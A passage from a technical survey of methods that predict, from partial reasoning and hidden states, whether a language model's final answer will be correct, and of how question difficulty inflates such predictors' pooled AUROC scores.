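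A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 27 percent of responses to grade-school word problems, 43 percent of responses to MMLU questions and 63 percent of responses to a task of joining the last letters of names. It found none in a simple coin-flip task. In most responses without an abrupt change, one answer remained the most likely throughout. Many of the changes on MMLU came near the end of the response, where stopping saves little, while most of those on the word problems came near the middle.

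These figures describe changes in the model's answer, and a switch from one wrong answer to another does not affect the chance of success. The curves also follow greedy responses, whereas the continuations are sampled. Always taking the more likely branch can make the value drift, so the martingale property does not apply along such a path.

Sampling noise is a larger problem. If half of all possible continuations end in a given answer, an estimate of that share from 30 continuations has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so neighbouring estimates will often differ by 10 points or more even when the true share is the same. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined this noise in *Forking Fast*, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them trained to reason at length. They sampled 200 continuations per alternative token, and 1,000 for two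 of the questions. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if they come from sampling noise alone.

With enough samples, most of the apparent volatility disappeared. The curves became flat or drifted slowly, with occasional sharp changes at a few tokens or sentences. The analysis of the largest forks, where more than a fifth of the probability moved between answers from one position to the next, used 21 questions. So real forks exist, but they are much rarer than they appear in the jagged curves from small samples. The continuations in *Forking Fast* were at most 400 tokens long for the ordinary model and 1,536 for the reasoning model, and longer reasoning may behave differently.

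Some partial answers leave the outcome open. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, resampled attempts at competition mathematics problems with two small models and found 148 cases in which between one and three of four tries succeeded. After four more tries in each case, 55 had succeeded three to five times out of eight. Selecting mixed cases exaggerates how many are truly uncertain, but 58 percent were mixed again in the second set of four tries. The continuations were limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens, so some may have failed only because they ran out of space. When the odds are even, a perfect probe would output a value near 0.5, and only letting the model continue could give a monitor more information.

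## What unfinished answers reveal to a probe

If a partial answer contains new information about success, a probe on its hidden states should predict success more accurately than a probe on the prompt's hidden states. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) compared the two for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems: olympiad problems, Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12) and multiple-choice algebra questions (AQuA). With 90 percent of the response available, the probe was at most six percentage points more accurate than before the first token, and it was slightly less accurate for two of the six pairs of model and problem set.

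### One response, probed at every tenth

The models answered with greedy decoding (temperature zero) and wrote at most 512 tokens. For each model and problem set, Afzal and colleagues assembled 10,000 responses for training and 1,000 for testing. Half were correct, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They cut each response at every tenth of its length and trained a small network to predict from the hidden state of the last remaining token whether the full response would be correct. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on features from BERT, an older and much smaller language model that receives the text but not the answering model's hidden states.

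| Model and problems | Predictor | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | Probe | 60.0 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| | BERT | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 50.6 |
| Llama, Olympiad | Probe | 76.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| | BERT | 69.1 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | Probe | 69.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| | BERT | 66.2 | 64.3 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | Probe | 64.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
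| | BERT | 60.1 | 63.7 | 68.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | Probe | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| | BERT | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | Probe | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| | BERT | 65.5 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 68.5 |

The figures are accuracies in percent. With 1,000 test responses, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many of the small changes along a row could be noise.

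For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe was right 76.4 percent of the time before generation and 75.9 percent after the whole response, so seeing the finished solution and its final answer did not improve its predictions. On AQuA, the probe's accuracy rose from 60 percent before generation to 69.4 percent after the whole response, but it had not improved by the halfway point.

Mistral's results on AQuA show the sharpest rise, from 67.4 to 80.2 percent, but it comes in the last tenth of the response. These responses average 255 tokens, so a monitor that waited until then would save very few of them. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's wrong responses often end by saying that the options seem to contain a mistake or that none of them fits. Such doubts are easy to detect, which may explain the late rise. BERT also improved on these responses, and at 90 percent it was slightly ahead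 of the probe.

In most other cases the probe beat BERT, so the hidden states contained information that BERT could not get from the words. But BERT is a weak baseline. It accepts at most 512 tokens, so it may have missed the end of some responses, and a stronger text model might have matched the probe.

Afzal and colleagues used the layer that had worked best in their earlier tests, which may favor the 0 percent column in a comparison with the later ones. The later columns also have an advantage, because nobody knows where the 50 percent mark of a response is until the response has ended.

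The probe's forecast did not depend on the model having already found its answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama partway through 100 responses from each set and told it to answer immediately. Halfway through the Olympiad responses, only 28 of the 100 answers matched the one the model later reached, although the probe had already reached its peak accuracy. The interruption itself disrupted the model, since only 57 answers matched even when the response was 99 percent complete. Still, the result suggests that the probe detected what kind of problem the model faced rather than the answer it was about to give.

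### Checking answers along the way

Reasoning models often write down an answer, check it and then try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct in six open-weight models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each chain of thought into paragraphs and treated words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check" as the start of a new line of reasoning. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find any answer in each stretch of text and mark it right or wrong. They merged stretches without an answer into a neighbouring stretch that had one, so each resulting chunk contains a labelled intermediate answer. The probe reads the hidden state at the chunk's last token.

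For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, but only 0.67 on a set of logic questions. It was also well calibrated on MATH, where its predicted probabilities differed from the actual rates by an average of 3 percentage points. The ranking transferred to harder problems better than the calibration did. A probe trained on MATH still had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, but its average calibration error there was 28 points, too large for an operator to compare its output directly with a fallback value.

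At the end of a chunk the answer is already in the text, so a probe there is checking an answer more than forecasting one. To test whether a probe could predict correctness earlier, Zhang and colleagues labelled each earlier paragraph by whether the next intermediate answer was right. On MATH, the probe was right about 65 percent of the time a tenth of the way into a chunk, 69 percent at the middle, 74 percent just before the end and 79 percent at the end. About 77 percent of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. AUROC, on which a constant prediction scores no better than chance, also rose over the chunk, mostly in the first and last tenths.

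An attempt can include a wrong intermediate answer and still end correctly. Suppose a model asked for half of 24 writes "24 × 2 = 48", then "Wait, half means dividing", and finishes with 12. A good probe on intermediate answers should give 48 a low score, because its label is "wrong". A monitor that treated this score as the chance of a correct final answer would stop an attempt that was about to recover. In other attempts, a model finds the right answer and then abandons it.

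Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop reasoning early, a purpose that suits it. Their system goes through the intermediate answers in order and returns the first one that the probe scores above a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 cut the tokens by about 24 percent, with 88.2 percent of answers correct against 88.6 percent for full reasoning. A threshold of 0.9 cut them by 19 percent with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of chunks got about 82.5 percent right, against 87.4 percent for a probe threshold of 0.8 that used a similar number of tokens. Like REFRAIN and ESTAR, this rule stops once the model seems to have its answer, so its success does not show that a low score would be a good reason to abstain.

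An attempt that fails can still pass through hidden states from which the model could have found the right answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied individual hidden states from a chain of thought into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. On average, 17 percent of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to a correct answer in the second run. A linear probe could distinguish these states from the others, with AUROCs that averaged 0.84 and 0.80 over 25 tasks.

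Mehrafarin and Konstas then combined the helpful and unhelpful states from each question into a single adjustment to the model's hidden state. With this adjustment, the two models correctly answered 64 and 70 percent of the questions they had got wrong both with and without written reasoning. The method cannot serve as a monitor because it needs the correct answer to sort the states, and testing many states against a known answer will also produce some successes by chance. The result does show that a probe can score well at detecting useful hidden states without predicting whether the attempt will succeed.

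### A forecast after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that after only four tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC stayed at around 0.8 past the hundredth token.

David used 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest, and generated one greedy response to each. The probe's input was the average hidden state of the last four tokens, taken at ten positions between token 4 and token 512. Two simpler signals did much worse than the probe. Prefix length and entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached an AUROC of only 0.59 even when combined.

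Four tokens are too few for the model to have made any progress on a competition problem, so the signal probably comes from the question. The mix of easy and hard problems makes this kind of prediction easier. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so its signal was not limited to group membership. The additional signal may still come from the question, because problems within a group also differ in difficulty. In a close reconstruction with a different model, Bulut obtained an AUROC of 0.849 across questions but 0.496, or chance, between attempts at the same question.

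The 512-token limit makes success harder to interpret. Reasoning models often need many more tokens on hard problems, and 566 of the 1,500 responses were long enough to reach the last position. If responses cut off by the limit counted as wrong, the probe was partly predicting which problems have short solutions.

The probe got worse at later positions, which the limit does not explain. David attributes the decline to a change in the sample: easy problems finish early, so the responses still running at token 400 come mostly from hard problems and are harder to tell apart. AUROC can therefore fall at later positions even if each response's hidden states remain just as informative. A fair comparison requires the same responses at every position.

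An early probe might also succeed because the model has already written its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this in a model that passes text through the same layers several times. Among 412 responses with no stated answer in the first 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. So early prediction does not depend on a visible answer. But only 45 of those responses were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every text-based predictor.

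### Differences that appear late

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports much less information at the start of answers to easier problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and the researchers recorded its hidden state just before each new step. A classifier using the first two steps had an average AUROC of about 0.63 across the model's layers. One using the last step and the moment just before the final answer averaged 0.83 and peaked at 0.87.

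The distances between successive hidden states followed the same pattern. Between the first and second steps, the distance was almost the same for correct and incorrect solutions (170.1 and 169.8). Between the last step and the answer, it was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, and balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions barely changed the late classifier's score, so length does not explain the result.

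David's early score was probably higher mainly because his problems vary more in difficulty, which gives a probe more to detect at the start. His set mixes easy and hard competition problems and leaves out the middle level, whereas GSM8K contains only grade-school problems. The late rise is consistent with another 2026 experiment, in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, where precise answers became readable from hidden states only one or two steps before the end.

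The best classifier that Sun and colleagues trained needs the hidden state from just before the final answer, so abstaining based on its prediction would save almost no computation. They used it to decide when to make the model take an extra step before answering. It flagged 12.3 percent of the 1,319 test responses, or about 162, and 90 of these were wrong. The extra step corrected 26 of the 90 but made 14 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 0.9 percentage points. Forcing an extra step on every response lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Abstaining on the flagged responses instead would have avoided 90 wrong answers and lost about 72 right ones, which is worthwhile only if the fallback value is above about 0.44.

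The classifier also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on 500 MATH problems and 0.64 on MMLU. When the model solved GSM8K problems without instructions to number its steps, the AUROC was only 0.60. The problems were the same, so the classifier relied on the format of the response as well as on signs of correctness.

### Scores from a separate model

Some systems run several attempts at the same question and stop the weakest early. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) does this with a small scorer that reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. This can save many tokens, since incorrect attempts can be long. On one AIME problem, incorrect attempts by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42,500 tokens, compared with 35,300 for correct ones.

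A separate model can also do the scoring, without access to the first model's hidden states. A process reward model is a language model trained to rate each step of a solution. In beam search, a system generates several candidates for the next step and continues from the ones the reward model rates highest. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, proposed rating each candidate after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and completing only the highest-rated ones. The correlation between ratings of partial and complete steps was above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64.

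The paper's abstract says that the risk of discarding the best candidate falls exponentially with the length of the partial text. The proof gives a somewhat different result. For N candidates, the bound is

P(best candidate rejected) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected partial rating and any other candidate's, and σ measures the noise. The proof assumes that the noise is independent between candidates and rarely takes extreme values. It also assumes that the expected partial ratings rank the candidates in the same order as the expected full ratings. This last assumption rules out steps that start badly and end well, the steps that early rejection is most likely to discard by mistake.

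The bound has no length term and falls exponentially with the square of the gap-to-noise ratio. With 16 candidates and a gap six times the noise, the risk is at most 0.2 percent. With a gap twice the noise, the formula gives 5.5, which is too large to be useful because a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper defines σ as the noise in the full rating once the partial rating is known, but the proof needs a limit on the noise in the partial ratings.

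A separate simplified model accounts for length by assuming that each token adds an independent random amount to a candidate's rating. After τ of a step's L tokens, the correlation between partial and full ratings is then √(τ/L). The gap between two candidates' expected ratings grows in proportion to τ, while the noise grows only with its square root, so under this model the risk would fall exponentially with length. But tokens in a calculation are not independent. In the example of halving 24, one arithmetic sign largely determines what follows, and the tokens before it don't show whether it will be wrong. Even under the simplified model, a correlation of 0.8 requires generating 64 percent of the step's tokens.

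The experimental results were also mixed. Early rejection cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9, and the paper reports no loss of performance. With 128-token prefixes, Qwen2.5-3B gained 3.5 to 10.6 points of accuracy on two sets of problems, SAT-MATH and MATH-500. But Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.1 to 8.1 points on both sets in every configuration. With the smaller of the two reward models, Llama's accuracy on SAT-MATH was lower with 128-token prefixes than with 64-token ones for every number of candidates, although a longer prefix should be safer.

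Cheshmi and colleagues compared the partial rating with the same reward model's rating of the finished step, so the high correlations don't establish that partial ratings can guide abstention. If the reward model is consistently wrong about a step, its two ratings will still agree. A correlation with the correctness of the final answer would be better evidence.

Reward models trained to score complete responses can do little better than guessing on partial ones. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven reward models in the usual way, to pick which of two responses people or a language model preferred. They chose correctly 84 to 94 percent of the time when given the full responses, but only 48 to 60 percent of the time when given the first half of each. Guessing would give 50 percent.

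Nikulkov then changed the training so that the score at every token had to predict both the final score and the score at the next token. A true value has both properties because it is a martingale. With this training, a 32-billion-parameter model chose correctly from the first halves 88.9 percent of the time, up from 60.1 percent, and did just as well as before on full responses. In one example, a response listing Fibonacci numbers contained a 10 in place of an 8. The retrained model's score dropped sharply at the mistake, then partly recovered as the later numbers were correct.

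Both responses in each of Nikulkov's pairs answer the same prompt, so the reward model cannot use the question's difficulty to choose between them. The 88.9 percent therefore reflects information in the partial responses. But the test measures which response people or a language model would prefer, and tone or formatting can reveal that from the first sentence, whereas a calculation error may not appear until later.

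## Separating a hard question from a failing attempt

Most studies of partial answers test their probes on attempts at many different questions. A probe can score well on such a test by detecting which questions are hard, even if it cannot detect whether a particular attempt is going wrong. This is the main objection to these pooled scores, because a decision made from the prompt alone can also use the question's difficulty, before the model generates anything. In 2026, several groups tested the objection by sampling many attempts at each question. They found that early in an attempt, probes mostly detect how hard the question is, and that information about the attempt itself tends to appear late.

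### Pairs from the same question and pairs from different questions

An AUROC is the average number of points that a predictor earns per success-failure pair: one if it scores the success higher, half for a tie and nothing otherwise. In a pooled test, N_same of the pairs come from the same question and N_diff from different questions. If the predictor earns an average of A_within points per same-question pair and A_between per different-question pair, then

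pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_within + N_diff × A_between) / (N_same + N_diff)

With λ for the share of pairs that come from the same question, this becomes

pooled AUROC = λ × A_within + (1 − λ) × A_between

A question-only baseline gives all attempts at a question the same score. Any two attempts at the same question therefore tie, so A_within is exactly 0.5, but A_between can still be close to 1.

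Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. A software agent attempted each task ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor never looks at an attempt and simply scores it with its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. The 20 attempts include ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

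| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 points, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the predictor is at chance within each task. In the formula, λ is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_between is 81/82, or about 0.99.

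λ is far smaller in larger benchmarks, because the number of same-question pairs grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of questions. If every question has the same number of attempts, λ equals the within-question share of outcome variance divided by the number of questions. For the two Django tasks, that share is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so λ is 0.36/2 = 0.18.

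In one of the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, an agent made ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. Of all the pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, only 0.068 percent came from the same task. Multiplying that share by 500 gives 0.34, so about a third of the variance in outcomes lay between attempts at the same task. Observing the attempts could therefore make a monitor's predictions within each task much more accurate, but this would change pooled AUROC very little. A predictor that ranked attempts perfectly within every task, but did no better than chance between tasks, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.5003.

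With one attempt per question, there are no same-question pairs, so λ is zero. Afzal et al. and David both used one greedy response per problem. Their probes may still have detected more than difficulty, because a probe that detects a mistake on an easy question will score that attempt below successful attempts at other questions, which also raises A_between. But a single pooled score can't show whether a probe detected mistakes or only difficulty. To find out, researchers need either a good question-only baseline for comparison or several attempts at each question.

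### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut measured how well a predictor can do without reading the question or the answer. Using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, Bulut scored each solution by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92 percent of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score depended only on whether that attempt was right. This score reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers on hidden-state probes report. The same method reached 0.917 on 64 GPQA-Diamond science questions, with 256 attempts at each by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

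The 0.873 also gives a rough idea of how much there is for a monitor to find. When the score is a yes or no, doubling the AUROC and subtracting 1 gives the difference between how often the other attempt is right when this one is right and how often it is right when this one is wrong. That difference is about 0.75 here, and for two interchangeable attempts at each problem, it equals the share of the variance in correctness that lies between problems. So about a quarter of the variance was left for anything specific to the attempt.

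A system usually has no record of past attempts at a new question, so the proxy is not a practical alternative to a probe. But it shows that a predictor can reach a pooled score in the published range without any information about the attempt.

Bulut also compared early signals with a baseline that a system could use in practice, and fixed the method in writing before looking at the held-out results. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted 89 MATH problems with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The baseline predicted success from the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text (such as length and number of equations) and which model was answering. A second predictor added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the attempt, including the entropy of the token probabilities and how far the hidden state moved between consecutive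 tokens.

On the held-out problems, the early measurements raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95 percent interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test showed no clear benefit but could not rule out a moderate one. It included only 33 attempts at 17 problems. About half were Gemma's, and these were of little use because the baseline already ranked them perfectly. For Ministral, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but with 17 attempts this difference could easily be chance.

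Four other positions between 128 and 2,048 tokens showed no detectable gain either. At three of the five positions, the extra measurements lowered the AUROC, which can happen when a predictor has too many inputs for the amount of training data. A probe on the full hidden states might have captured more than the fifteen summary measurements did, but a baseline that used the prompt's hidden states would also have been harder to beat.

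### The early probe within one question

Bulut's most informative experiment used a public set of 128 MATH problems with 256 solutions each, all generated by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut ran the stored solutions through a copy of the model and trained a linear probe using David's method. At token 4, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, almost the same as the 0.84 David reported for a different model.

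Bulut then tested whether the same probe could distinguish successful from failed attempts at a single problem. The model nearly always succeeded on most of the 128 problems, so this test used the 22 with enough successes and failures. These 22 problems had 5,632 attempts and accounted for 94 percent of the failures in the set. Within them, the probe's AUROC at token 4 was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed close to chance at all ten positions.

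| Tokens generated | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC, same probe | Within-question AUROC, question-centred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

The pooled AUROC also fell quickly as the model wrote, although almost exactly the same attempts contributed at each position up to token 256. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden states just after the prompt still contain much information about the question, which fades as the model generates its own text. If so, the probe at token 4 was close to a prompt-only probe.

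The reconstruction fits David's first result better than the later ones. At token 100, David's AUROC was still around 0.8, while Bulut's was about 0.55. David trained the probe on about 1,200 problems rather than 128, which gives it more chance to learn to recognize difficulty, and the 512-token limit on responses may also have raised its score. Bulut's experiment therefore shows how a probe can reach 0.84 after four tokens without any information about the attempt, but it doesn't show what David's probe was detecting at token 100.

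A probe trained on many questions at once may also miss information about the attempt, because difficulty is easier to learn. To check this, Bulut subtracted each question's average hidden state from the hidden states of all its attempts, which leaves only the differences between attempts. A probe trained on these question-centred states and tested on unseen questions reached its highest AUROC, 0.556, at token 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), so the signal was probably real but weak. Computing the average requires many attempts at the same question, so the method is useful for research but can't monitor a single attempt.

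Bulut then trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Most of the signal came from three problems, whose probes reached AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 after only four tokens. When Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 probes reached between 0.53 and 0.76 by chance, so the first two results are well above that range and the third is barely above it. In the first two problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model had apparently answered without much reasoning, and this was detectable from its first words. In the third problem the lengths were similar, so the failures may have differed in content from the start.

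These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they hardly affect an average weighted by failures. But the model solved them 81 to 93 percent of the time, so a prompt-only rule would normally let every attempt through, and a monitor could catch some of the failures the rule would miss. On problems that the model usually failed, where a prompt-only rule can already abstain, the separate probes found nothing.

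The experiment has several weaknesses. Bulut's copy of the model stored its parameters at a reduced precision of 4 bits, and its most probable next token matched the stored text about 91 percent of the time. The copying could have erased a faint difference between attempts, although the copy preserved enough information for a pooled AUROC of 0.849. All 22 problems come from mathematics, and the same small model answered them all. Bulut also ran the question-centred and separate probes after seeing the main results.

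### The same drop in other models

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found a similar drop in four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 32 attempts at each question from GSM8K, MATH and a Big-Bench Hard logic task about putting three objects in order. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from 15 percent of the way through each attempt, then scored it both across and within questions.

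| Questions | AUROC across questions | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BBH | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These are averages over the four models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was at least 0.13 lower within questions than across them. The exception was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.63 across GSM8K questions and 0.62 within them.

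He and colleagues also checked whether the early signal could arise because a model had already worked out its answer. They cut off GSM8K attempts by two of the models at various points, added the words "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. Early in the attempts, almost none of the completions were right, even though a probe could already predict final success well across questions. The probe's AUROC fell as the attempts went on, then rose again. The early fall matches Bulut's account, in which information about the prompt fades, and the later rise suggests a different kind of information replaces it.

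A simpler signal shows the same pattern in somewhat larger models. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters on AIME and GPQA-Diamond questions. It measured token certainty mainly as the gap in log probability between the most probable next token and the twentieth, averaged over the whole response. This gap correctly ranked 80 percent of pairs of correct and incorrect responses when the two came from different questions, but only 58 percent when they came from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because 99 percent of the pairs came from different questions.

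The contrast between 80 and 58 percent somewhat exaggerates the difference. Same-question pairs exist only for questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, whereas the other comparison includes questions that it always or never solves, which are the easiest to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues also found that average certainty correctly ranked two questions by success rate 74 percent of the time for all questions and 67 percent of the time for those with mixed outcomes. The average within-question AUROC was 0.615, and the gap between this and 67 percent could be due to chance.

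A model's certainty over the opening tokens of a response already helped predict which questions it would get right, but it was close to chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Certainty towards the end of the response distinguished them better, though still modestly. Certainty over the final answer alone had an average within-question AUROC of 0.633.

### An early signal in hurried answers

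The best evidence for an early signal about the attempt comes from further tests in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The 2.6-billion-parameter looped model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of logical rules. The probe again read the first 48 tokens of attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74 percent of the time. This test had only 73 pairs, with an interval of 64 to 83 percent, but the figure was still 71 percent over a larger set of 237 pairs.

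The probe seems to have detected attempts that were about to answer too soon. In 78 percent of the 237 pairs, the incorrect attempt stated its answer first. The probe picked the correct attempt in 76 percent of those pairs, but in only 52 percent of the others. Likewise, in two of Bulut's three problems, the failed solutions were much shorter than the successful ones. Usually, though, shorter attempts at the same question are more often right, so a monitor could not simply treat brevity as a warning.

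A TF-IDF classifier that read the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe within questions, so a monitor would not need hidden states to catch hurried answers of this kind. The probe's result did not clearly carry over to other settings. It picked the correct attempt 53 percent of the time on GSM8K and 57 percent of the time with another version of the model, and both intervals included 50 percent.

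### What within-question training finds near the end

He and colleagues also trained probes to compare attempts at the same question. Their method, PAIR (Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning), uses phrases such as "Step 2" or "Next" to divide each attempt into steps. It then groups the steps into a fixed number of phases by their relative position in the attempt. This avoids comparing, say, the second step of a three-step solution with the second step of a ten-step one.

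For each phase, PAIR takes a hidden state h⁺ from a successful attempt and a hidden state h⁻ from a failed attempt at the same question. It trains a linear scorer s to make the following loss small, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻))

The loss is small when the successful attempt scores clearly higher than the failed one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out, and learning how hard the question is does not reduce the loss.

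The AUROC within questions generally rose from phase to phase. In the final phase it averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 across the 12 combinations of model and question set, so a linear scorer can find information specific to the attempt. But the final phase comes just before the model states its conclusion, so stopping then saves little. An ordinary probe trained across questions and read just before the answer averaged 0.72 within questions, so much of the improvement over the early probes comes from reading later in the attempt.

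The outcome is harder to predict in early phases, but it is still easier to change then. He and colleagues added PAIR's learned direction to the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it solved GSM8K problems. Doing this only in the first phase corrected 32 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have failed and spoiled 3 percent of those that would have succeeded. The same intervention in the last phase changed no outcomes. This fits the idea that the outcomes of many attempts are not yet settled early on.

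### Checkpoints that reveal the future

When researchers compare attempts of different lengths, they often measure each one at a fixed fraction of its final length, such as 25 percent. A monitor cannot do this because the final length is unknown until the attempt ends. Measuring at a fraction of the final length can also reveal the outcome. Suppose successful attempts at a question run to 200 tokens and failed ones to 400. At the 25 percent mark, the successful attempts have 50 tokens and the failed ones 100, so a predictor that only counts tokens can separate them perfectly. A real monitor would have to decide at a fixed token count, such as token 50, where every attempt has the same length.

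Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this look-ahead leak in a rebuilt version of Automata, a published monitor for software agents that summarises an agent's activity as a sequence of states. The monitor's AUROC was 0.630 at 25 percent of the run's final length, but 0.566 at a fixed turn after a similar amount of activity. The final length alone gave 0.614. The leak could also help a probe on hidden states, since the same study found that probes could recover the length of an agent's run from those states almost perfectly.

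The leak affects the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, who cut responses at every tenth of their length. It could have helped only the later checkpoints, not the prediction made before the first token. For most of the response, those checkpoints were still at most slightly better than that first prediction, so the finding that a partial answer adds little holds. A real-time monitor, without the leak, might have gained even less.

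He and colleagues also set their 15 percent checkpoint and their phases from the length of the finished attempt. This leak of the final length could have raised the within-question scores at 15 percent, but most of these were close to chance. It could also have made the middle phases look more informative than they would be to a monitor. The final phase is less of a problem, because a monitor can see the concluding phrase when the model writes it.

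Fixed token positions, which David used, avoid the leak, but researchers then have to compare the same attempts at every position.

### Difficulty that appears only during the attempt

A probe that cannot distinguish between attempts at the same question may still improve an abstention decision. The reward for continuing depends on the chance that the final answer will be correct, regardless of whether a hard question or a failing attempt lowers that chance. If the model's first steps show that a question is harder than it looked, the system can act on that information even though every other attempt would have revealed it too.

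Suppose a prompt-only probe gives 100 questions the same estimate, 0.7. The model solves 80 of them 85 percent of the time, but the other 20 contain a trap and it solves those only 10 percent of the time. The probe is calibrated, since the average success rate is 70 percent. With a fallback value of 0.3, a prompt-only rule answers every question and earns 70 points on average. A monitor that detects the traps after 100 tokens can abstain on those 20 questions, earning 6 points from the fallback and an average of 68 from the rest, for a total of 74. The monitor's within-question AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all attempts at a question the same score.

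A better prompt-only probe might also gain the four extra points, so a fair test has to give the baseline the prompt's hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes such a test on its logic task. A baseline using facts about the question, the model's token confidence and its hidden state at the end of the prompt had a pooled AUROC of 0.709. Adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the attempt raised it to 0.758. The interval for the gain ran from 0.01 to 0.09, and the test included only 59 failed attempts. Some of the gain may also reflect the hurried answers rather than difficulty, but either signal would help a system decide whether to abstain.

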